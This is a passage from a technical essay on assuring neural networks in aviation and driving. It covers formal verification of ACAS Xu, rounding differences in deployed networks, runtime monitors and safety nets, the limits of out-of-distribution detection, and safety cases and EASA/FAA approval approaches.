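The last result confirmed a disagreement with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Unlike simulation, the proofs cover every input in the stated ranges, although rounding errors in Reluplex itself could affect them. The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes each, including the strong-turn question that Reluplex had left open.

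These properties cover only a small part of the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) build safety nets around similar networks because formal verification had not established full agreement with a complete table.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether aircraft collide depends on a series of them. An advisory to turn left and another to turn right a few seconds later may each be reasonable, yet together they can return the aircraft to its original heading. Checking whether the system prevents collisions requires a *closed-loop* analysis, which includes the aircraft's movement and the new inputs that each turn produces.

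Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a near collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same height, and worked backwards from it:

1. Divide all near-collision states into boxes by position, speed and heading.
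2. For each box and each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the box safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is where encounters begin, so reaching it means that the rounded system allows a near collision.

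The search covered about 1.27 million starting cases and usually found a near collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks and exact inputs to check whether rounding had caused the near collisions, and they still happened.

In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause.

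Random simulation would have found few of these cases. In 1.5 million random encounters at constant height difference, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions. When the height difference was also changing, they found one in about 21 million encounters. The backward search also found failures at much higher speeds than any in their simulations.

Bak and Tran did obtain a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. That range starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof would be little use for most unmanned aircraft. It also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, and it checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They say standard methods could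 extend the analysis to continuous time.

The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the proof, because a system that fails with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight is clearly unsafe in those encounters. Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the original table, so the counterexamples don't show that compression caused the failures. These results are also consistent with the earlier proofs, which covered individual advisories and never established that following those advisories would prevent a collision.

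### Proving the wrong property

Katz and colleagues found that the networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, which violated the property being checked. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn for a while. The developers decided that this was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong.

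The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities such as distance, speed and angle, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. For images, nobody can write a requirement such as "the picture contains a runway" as a formula over pixels. Developers can prove some of the partial requirements discussed earlier, but for images they usually prove that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to photographs that people have already labelled. If a label is wrong, the proof may show only that the network consistently gives the wrong answer near that photograph.

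The sets of pictures in such proofs can be extremely small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second, with a camera taking ten frames a second, moves seven metres between frames. Covering that distance would take about 350,000 such proofs, each for a range of 0.02 millimetres.

Engineers can make up for the missing formula by attaching a second network that generates the camera images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for a camera-based system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, then generates the camera image and calculates a steering command. Engineers can therefore state properties in terms of position and heading. Several tools solved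 all 60 instances in the benchmark. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so engineers have to check the generator as they would a simulator.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A neural network adds long lists of numbers, and different processors and compilers may add them in different orders.

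Rounding affects the verifiers too. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one software version and processor type for checking counterexamples. They note that an input very close to the limit might count as a counterexample in one implementation but not in another.

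Moving a network to onboard hardware can change it further. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The network estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, because helicopters have no sensor for it. It uses 14 flight measurements, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumed design assurance level C.

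The correct weight for a given set of measurements could not be specified, so the accuracy requirement is statistical: the average error must be less than 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight. On test data it was 1.9 per cent. So that this result would also apply to the onboard software, the software's output was required to match the trained network's bit for bit.

Eight of the nine builds tested, which used different processors, compilers and number formats, matched the trained network on the test data. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding once at the end instead of after each step. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. The combined instruction is more accurate, but it isn't what the trained network computed. A stricter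 compiler setting turned the instruction off and restored the match.

Valot and colleagues also used interval bounds to prove that values inside the network stay within the ranges their number formats can hold. This is a good use of proof because the property is exact, covers every permitted input and can be checked without knowing the helicopter's true weight. The original design didn't limit these values, so the researchers replaced some of its functions with versions that cut values off at 0 and 1. This changes the network's outputs, so its accuracy has to be checked again, and the network may need further training to restore it.

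The exact match is a test result, not a proof. It held on all 2,110 test samples, so if the samples are independent, the failure-free rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the outputs differ on fewer than about one input in 700. Engineers could make a stronger argument from the compiled code. If they showed that both versions perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, it would follow that the outputs agree on every input.

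Where an exact match is impractical, engineers can use a safety margin instead. If a verifier proves that the runway finder places every corner within 1.9 pixels of its true position for a set of pictures, and engineers prove that conversion moves no corner by more than 0.1 pixels on that set, the onboard version meets the two-pixel limit for those pictures. A margin is harder to obtain for a system such as ACAS Xu, which picks the advisory with the best score. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

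## Limiting the learned part while it runs

Testing can't show that a network's dangerous errors are rare enough for an airliner, and proofs cover only some of its properties. Engineers can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm by adding a *runtime monitor*. This is a simple program, assured in the ordinary way, that checks the network while it runs and can reject or replace its output.

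Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely. They prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, set a time limit, and check that its output is in order. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

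Nobody has an equally conclusive check for a runway position. For control systems, Sha proposes checking where a command would lead instead of whether it is correct. Crenshaw (2008) traces this approach, the *Simplex architecture*, to a 2001 paper by Sha. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

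### Switching before it is too late

Let *R* be the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the system safe. The monitor accepts a command only if

*every state the system could reach before the next check is in R*

A monitor that waits for visible danger switches too late, as the first one did in NASA's F-15 simulations.

For the runway finder, the obvious fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. Suppose, for illustration, that it is descending at 3.5 metres per second, that the monitor and engines take two seconds to respond, and that the aircraft then accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared. Before it starts to climb, it loses

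*3.5 × 2 + 3.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 13 metres*

If the switch happens below 13 metres, the wheels touch the ground. That may be tolerable on the runway but not beside it, so the monitor has to trigger the switch above 13 metres, plus a margin. Waiting for three bad frames in a row, to avoid reacting to a single glitch, uses another metre of height.

For most systems, *R* is much harder to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups: working out a formula in advance, proving safety on demand during operation, and storing an approximation of the region. In all of them, less computing time means more caution, because a rough approximation has to leave out states that are safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that each application needs its own rule, so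 engineers cannot simply reuse an existing one.

Zheng and colleagues describe a less drastic option called shielding, which blocks or alters a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in control. They also warn that engineers can prove some properties at design time but cannot monitor them while the system runs, because those properties depend on hidden states or future events.

### Braking for an obstacle in the next lane

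*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) measured how much this kind of caution reduces a simulated car's performance. It started from an earlier design, in which a lidar detector based on geometry backs up a learned driving system. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx + b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the safety layer brakes the car to a halt.

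To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Without the safety layer, the car hit an obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs. The layer prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless, the car finished all ten runs without the layer but only one with it, because the layer couldn't tell which lane the obstacle was in and stopped the car in the other nine.

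Bansal and colleagues then let the safety layer use the network's own lane detection, and the car finished seven runs out of ten with no collisions. In a separate simulator, they let the safety layer send the obstacle's position to the planner, which could then choose a new path. The car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs.

They argue that relying on the network's lane detection doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. This is only partly convincing, because by their own formulas the new design can be riskier than the old one when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. They treat the two as independent because neither feeds into the other, but both come from one network reading the same sensors, so heavy rain could disrupt both. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would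 not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe.

### A list of the network's mistakes

If engineers know the right answer for every input, they can store a correction for each of the network's errors. Christensen and colleagues did this for simplified relatives of ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They call the result a safety net and build it as follows:

1. Start with a table that gives the right advisory at every point on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times.
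2. Train networks on the whole table. Memorising is the aim here, since there are no other grid points to generalise to.
3. Run the networks on every grid point, and store the right advisory wherever they are wrong.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and the network's advisory otherwise.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
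|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The advisories are correct at every grid point. The speed on the workstation is ample for a system that updates once a second, although avionics processors are slower.

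The memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their safety nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real ACAS X would need, while their own grids are far smaller. The safety nets give only one advisory per grid point, so a plain array with one byte per point could store the same advisories without a network, in about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink its plain array to about 17 MiB. A network could still save space on a full-scale table if it stayed as accurate, because the list of exceptions would then be much shorter than the table. The researchers haven't tested this, and they present their nets as a demonstration of the method.

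The guarantee has limits too. Grid points are 9 degrees apart in direction, so rounding can shift an intruder that is 40,000 feet away about 3,100 feet sideways. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier safety net had proofs covering the whole region between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Agreement with the table also prevents collisions only if following the table would prevent them.

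A safety net needs a complete specification, which the table supplies. It therefore removes a network's unpredictability in a task where nobody needed its tolerance. The runway finder can't have a safety net, because nobody can list the correct corners for every possible picture.

### What a monitor can look at

Without a list of right answers, a monitor has to look for signs that an answer may be wrong.

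| What it checks | Runway example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Visibility is at least 3 km | Errors in good weather |
| Novelty of the input | The picture resembles the training pictures | Errors on familiar-looking pictures |
| Plausibility of the output | The corners form a runway shape that grows steadily | A motorway |
| Disagreement between channels | Satellite navigation puts the runway in the same place | Errors that both channels make |
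| Internal representation | The network has registered runway edges and markings | Errors made despite the right features |

Much of the research is about detecting novel inputs, usually called *out-of-distribution detection*. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target and that researchers should judge monitors by how well they reject wrong answers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based landing, repeats their reasoning that a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain images that the trained network gets wrong.

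A monitor must accept correct answers as well as reject wrong ones, since one that rejected everything would catch every wrong answer. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore propose measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost by using it.

### Inside a landing network

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor of the last kind in the table. They say that EASA asks in its guidance for monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation, but that there has been no method for monitoring the third.

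Their network does the same job as the runway finder, locating the four corners of a runway. It divides a picture into 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. A final step uses these lists to weight the patches, and places each corner at the weighted average of the patches' positions. Because this step has only about 1,500 parameters, the lists must already contain almost all the information the network has extracted from the picture.

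Single numbers in a list rarely mean anything to people, so the researchers looked for combinations that do. They approximated each list *z* as

*z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂*

where the *d*s are 512 fixed patterns, called atoms, and at most eight of the *x*s differ from zero for any one patch. This kept more than 90 per cent of the variation in the lists.

Valentin and colleagues then separated atoms that reflect the runway from atoms that reflect the look of the picture. All the pictures show runway approaches, but they came from four sources that look different, including a flight simulator and satellite imagery. If an atom is active about equally often in all four, it probably responds to something that runway approaches have in common. They called the half of the atoms whose frequency of activity varied least across the sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". The contentful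 atoms they inspected responded to features such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon.

The final step placed 82 per cent of its weight on contentful atoms, which is mildly reassuring. However, a second network, trained from scratch, placed 80 per cent there and had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. An assessor could not have told from this measure which network was better. The labels can also be wrong. The researchers note that an atom that responded to clear sky would count as contentful if all four sources showed only clear skies.

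The monitor adds up positive weights for the atoms that are active in a picture and rejects the picture if the total is too low. Using only 34 of the 512 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random picture with a runway scored higher than a random picture without one 96 per cent of the time. About 78 per cent of the 34 atoms were contentful.

The test was easy because the pictures without a runway were crops of the same images, cut so that all four corners of the runway fell outside the frame. The monitor can therefore detect when the runway is missing, but Valentin and colleagues did not test whether it can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway or identifies a motorway as a runway. An ordinary classifier trained to detect whether a runway is present might do as well. The best reason to pursue the monitoring method is that, unlike such a classifier,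 it shows an engineer which features the network failed to find.

An alarm with an AUROC of 0.96 can also raise many false alarms. If the scores for pictures with and without a runway follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 95 per cent of the pictures without a runway also rejects about 20 per cent of the pictures with one.

### Ten thousand alarms

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high when real problems are rare. If 100 scenes in a million lie outside the operational design domain and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

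| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only about one alarm in 106 is correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be correct.

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false is still worth having if missing one bad scene is more than about 105 times as harmful as one needless fallback, and a crash is far more than 105 times as bad as a go-around. But this assumes that the network fails in every scene outside the domain and in none inside it. Suppose it gets 60 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes wrong, along with 200 of the familiar ones. The monitor then catches 57 of the errors in unfamiliar scenes and about two of those in familiar scenes, or 59 out of 260. This example shows the practical importance of Guérin and colleagues' argument against judging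 monitors by how well they detect novelty.

False alarms can also make a system less safe, because people find ways to suppress them. Uber did this with the one-second pause that delayed braking in Tempe. Christensen and colleagues say that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

False alarms also add up over many frames. In an approach of 1,000 frames, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame means ten false alarms per landing on average. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent, because errors in neighbouring frames are correlated.

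### Why no detector recognises everything new

A better novelty detector would ease this arithmetic, but there are mathematical limits to how good one can be. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a program that has seen only familiar examples can learn to reject unfamiliar ones. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. They prove that learning requires, for every α,

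*lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs*

Each "lowest error" is that of whichever rule does best on that group of inputs, so the two can come from different rules. Suppose some rule classifies every familiar input correctly. A rule that rejects everything is never wrong about unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if some pictures could belong to either group, no single rule can be right in both cases, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. For example, a picture of a runway lightly dusted with snow might come from an ordinary winter morning that the training data cover or from the edge of a storm that they don't. The best way to treat it depends on how common such storms are, which can't be learned from the training data.

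Learning can fail even when the two groups never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, a detector can then learn to handle every case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that the result gives little practical assurance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar limits for AUROC, so leaving the threshold open doesn't avoid the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learning, which makes several of the impossible cases learnable, but not all.

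These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still be useful without being universal. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A monitor can therefore probably learn to reject images taken with the lens cap on. But the images that most need rejecting look nearly normal, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a monitor can learn to reject those.

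### Whether caution cancels the benefit

The designers used a network because it might find a snow-covered runway that no rule had allowed for. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar pictures will also reject pictures of that runway. In the earlier illustration, the network failed on 40 of 2,000 snowy approaches. A monitor that refused all snow would prevent those 40 failures but also discard 1,960 correct answers. The combined system would then report no runway in snow, just as the hand-written program did.

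Defenders of monitors can reply that a refusal does little harm when the system has a safe fallback. The network still helps in rain and at dusk, and in snow the aircraft goes around or lands by other means. People can also predict a refusal, which they can't do for the network's answer. The shutdown of the UK's flight-planning software disrupted travel but left aircraft safe. Many regulators and operators would accept such disruption if it is the worst a monitor can cause.

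The reply is sound, but it means the system has given up tolerance to regain predictability. The system loses less tolerance if the monitor checks the runway position the network reports instead of the picture. Suppose the monitor accepts any picture, snowy or not, as long as the reported runway is within 50 metres of its position according to satellite navigation and the airport's survey. It would reject a motorway a kilometre away while still letting the network find runways in snow. But it would also accept an answer 40 metres to one side, which could put the aircraft on the grass. A tighter limit would require more accurate navigation, and an aircraft with navigation accurate enough for landing wouldn't need the camera.

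The objection therefore holds for novelty monitors but is much weaker against monitors of consequences, which are only as good as the independent information they use. The obstacle experiment is consistent with this. The safety layer stopped needlessly in nine runs out of ten when its only information was that something was nearby, and in three out of ten when it also had information about the lanes.

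### When refusing is not safe

Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with a painkiller after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, yet the pump must be safe whatever the patient requests. Refusing a dose leaves the patient in pain but alive, so refusal is a safe fallback. A ventilator has no equivalent fallback, because stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

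Other systems can use their fallback only a limited number of times. An aircraft can go around after a refusal, but if snow caused the first refusal, it will probably cause a second. The aircraft then has to divert, and the same storm may cover the nearest airports. The number of refusals it can safely handle depends on its fuel, and is zero below the height at which a go-around works. Because refusals can share a cause, engineers should count a run of them as one event instead of multiplying their probabilities.

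The F-15's monitors handed control back to conventional software, which is a sensible fallback when the network misbehaves in a healthy aircraft. But if the aircraft is so badly damaged that only the network can fly it, the same switch could cause a crash. To prove their guarantee, Bansal and colleagues assume that the car starts in a state with a safe action available and that each safe action leads to another such state, which rules this problem out. An assessor has to check these assumptions for every situation in which the monitor might intervene.

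### Errors that the monitor shares

If the rest of the aircraft could catch all but one in a thousand of the runway finder's dangerous errors, as supposed earlier, testing the network would become feasible. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of errors misses fifty times too many for this. Even a much better monitor is limited by faults that affect both it and the network. If one dangerous error in a hundred comes from a smear on the lens that also stops the monitor from detecting the error, the monitor can catch at most 99 per cent.

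Testers also cannot easily show that a monitor catches 999 errors in 1,000. By the failure-free rule, they would need about 3,000 independent dangerous errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. A network that makes one such error in 10,000 landings would take about 30 million landings to produce them, which is the amount of testing the monitor was supposed to avoid. Testers can inject faults instead, as Bansal and colleagues did, but this gives evidence only about the kinds of fault they think to inject.

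The case for a monitor therefore has to rest mainly on analysis, so the monitor needs to be simple. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's 2001 paper as finding that reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on how different the channels are. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the core or stop it from running on time.

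A simple monitor also needs its own inputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the safety layer uses data from a processing stage that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, a fault in that stage can make both fail, and the guarantee no longer holds. A runway monitor that reads the same camera as the network has this weakness, however carefully its code is written. A monitor that uses satellite navigation and a radio altimeter avoids it, but may still share a power supply with the network, or a database that contains the wrong runway coordinates.

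### The pilot as the fallback

Many designs hand control to a person when the monitor cannot handle a situation. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, so the handover replaces one unverified component with another. It may still be an improvement if the person is better than the learned component at the remaining task.

Time is the most obvious constraint. If handing over to a pilot adds three seconds to the go-around in the earlier example, the aircraft loses about 24 metres instead of 13 before it climbs. The pilot may need much longer than that to work out what has gone wrong, especially after hundreds of uneventful landings. In Tempe, the operator was there to take over but was looking away from the road.

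The pilot's errors aren't independent of the network's either. The same fog obscures the runway for both, and the monitor hands over to the pilot when the picture is poor. The average pilot error rate across all landings would therefore understate the rate in the landings handed to the pilot. A fairer estimate would come from simulator trials in which pilots take over without warning, in the conditions that trigger the monitor, and after enough false alarms to make them doubt it.

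In the collision-avoidance design that Christensen and colleagues use, the pilot has to judge whether each advisory is safe before following it. A pilot can notice that a descent would lead into a hillside. But pilots need the advisory largely because they cannot reliably tell, within seconds, whether to turn left or right to avoid an unseen aircraft, so they cannot reliably check an advisory to turn.

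## Making the safety case and getting approval

The runway team now has requirements, a coverage analysis, failure counts, a few proofs and a monitor. None of these alone shows that an aircraft may land with the system switched on. A *safety case* joins them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assessor who isn't convinced can then point to the claim they reject or the evidence they find too weak.

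Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS so that teams can build such a case for a learned component as they develop it. In each of its six stages, the team fills in an *argument pattern*, a template of linked claims with places for evidence. A bad result in a late stage can send the team back to an early one.

### The runway system's case

In *scoping*, the team decides which of the aircraft's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. They ignore the technology when they do this, so a requirement might be to report the runway's position accurately enough to keep the aircraft in a safe corridor. The requirements can be less demanding if satellite navigation or a pilot could catch some of the component's errors, but the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. The top claim of the component's safety case is that the component meets its allocated requirements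 in the defined environment. The team records as an assumption that those requirements are the right ones, and the safety case for the whole aircraft has to support that assumption.

*Safety requirements* express the allocated requirement in measurable terms, such as corner errors in pixels and performance in snow. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking them by expert review or by simulating a component that meets them. The runway team could feed the autopilot corners that are wrong by exactly two pixels in the worst directions, which would expose the fault found earlier, where a permitted error puts the aircraft 250 metres too close.

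*Data management* produces three separate sets of pictures. Developers use one for training and another for testing during development, and keep the third for verification. The team logs each compromise, such as using pictures from a different type of aircraft, and why it thinks the pictures are still valid. In *model learning*, the developers choose a network, train it and run their own tests. *Model verification* checks the chosen network against the safety requirements with the third set of pictures. *Model deployment* puts the network into the aircraft's systems and tests it there.

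| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The team knows how the network could endanger a landing | Hazard analysis | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Safety requirements | A network that meets them keeps the aircraft in the corridor | Simulated landings with the worst permitted errors | Faults in the simulator |
| Data management | The pictures cover the operational design domain and have correct labels | Cells covered, labelling rule, label checks | Unlisted conditions, such as smoke |
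| Model learning | The training and the choice of network were sound | Training records, results for several seeds | Reliance on a cue that other airports lack |
| Model verification | Fewer than one landing in 10,000 has a dangerous error | Test approaches at new airports, proofs of stability | Differences between tests and service |
| Model deployment | The rest of the aircraft catches all but one in 1,000 of those errors | Analysis of the monitor, injected faults | Faults that affect both network and monitor |

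If the last two claims hold, a dangerous error gets through in fewer than one landing in ten million. But with the illustrative test results given earlier, the case fails at verification. The network's weighted failure rate was 0.056 per cent, more than five times the limit of 0.01 per cent. Excluding snow from the operational design domain lowers it only to 0.036 per cent. Even in clear weather the measured rate is 0.02 per cent, but that comes from a single failure in 5,000 approaches, so the true rate could be nearly one in 1,000.

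The team could improve the network or try to show that the monitor misses no more than one error in 5,600, though the team already struggles to support an easier claim. It could also claim less by limiting the network to drawing a box on a screen for a pilot who can see the runway. That use needs a weaker argument, and the same evidence might be enough for it.

The doubts in the last column also add up. The argument fails if any one of the six claims is false. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each claim, the chance that all six are true is 74 per cent if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 70 per cent if they are not. A long safety case may therefore be weak even if each step is fairly convincing.

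### Reasons to believe and reasons to doubt

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to find mostly evidence that it is. In hazard analysis, people look for ways the system could cause an accident, so they look in different places. For example, a runway team that wants to show its network works in rain will collect rainy approaches and count successes, while a team trying to make it fail might think of a wet taxiway that reflects the runway lights.

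The usual example of a poor safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The air force's support team and its contractors had drawn up the safety case over the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. He also concluded that the people who prepared this one had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

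Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that the method itself should require disagreement. They want independent reviewers who gain nothing from approval to challenge each case, and they want the case to include explicit counter-evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the team records *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. It must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. For example, the claim "the network finds the runway in snow" might have the defeater "it is following the edge lights, which some airfields lack". The team could settle that by testing the network on pictures of snowy runways with the lights off.

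Assurance 2.0 also asks how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. Suppose a network that can handle real snow has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test with simulated snow, and one that can't has an 80 per cent chance. An assessor who began with even odds and sees a pass should be

*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent*

confident that the network can handle snow, so the test was hardly worth running. If the incapable network had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, as it might in trials at snowy airfields it has never seen, a pass would raise the confidence to 90 per cent. Both results would look equally good as a tick in a table.

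This reply answers Leveson's objection in principle, but in practice it works only if the challengers have enough time, access and authority. A developer under pressure can write weak defeaters as easily as weak evidence. Approval by checklist has a similar problem, because people can tick boxes without looking for hazards. A safety case at least shows its reasoning, so a hostile reader can attack it. The runway table is more useful with its last column, and an assessor should be suspicious of a case in which that column is nearly empty.

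### Approving the way it was made

A regulator still has to decide what kind of evidence should count most. EASA's approach, like DO-178C, relies heavily on the development process. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic actions to show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The resulting component should meet its requirements, generalise well enough and be robust.

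Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side and test the results up the right, matching each test to a requirement at the same level. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, developers set data requirements, collect the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the model on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because converting it for that hardware may have changed it.

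Bezzecchi and colleagues list some of the resulting objectives. Applicants must check the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data, measure performance on independent data, and show that the model doesn't degrade when moved to its operating platform. They must also give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are practical only for modest error rates, according to the earlier calculations.

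EASA also wants two kinds of explanation. One must let engineers and auditors understand the model's behaviour well enough to find faults and justify it. The other must let pilots and controllers interpret the model's output in time to act on it. Where nobody can fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects extra measures to limit the remaining risk.

### Approving what was made

The FAA is less comfortable with this emphasis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, it is concerned that the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates on development processes instead of evaluating the finished product. The FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

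| Characteristic | What it might mean for the runway finder |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What it reports inside the operational design domain, and outside it |
| Expected error | The estimated error on future approaches |
| Level of confidence | How sure the team is of those estimates |
| Sensitivity | How far the corners move when the picture changes slightly |
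| Data completeness | Whether the pictures cover every permitted condition |

The fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed are good evidence for the FAA's side, because an assessor could not have predicted from any audit of the process which of them would perform best on pixelated pictures.

But an assessor needs some facts that aren't visible in the finished model. For example, an assessor can't tell from the weights how many networks the team tried on its held-out pictures before choosing this one, or whether annotators mislabelled any of the data. The FAA defines precision by comparing a network's outputs with the expected outputs in the modelling data, so a network that repeats its annotators' mistakes will look very precise.

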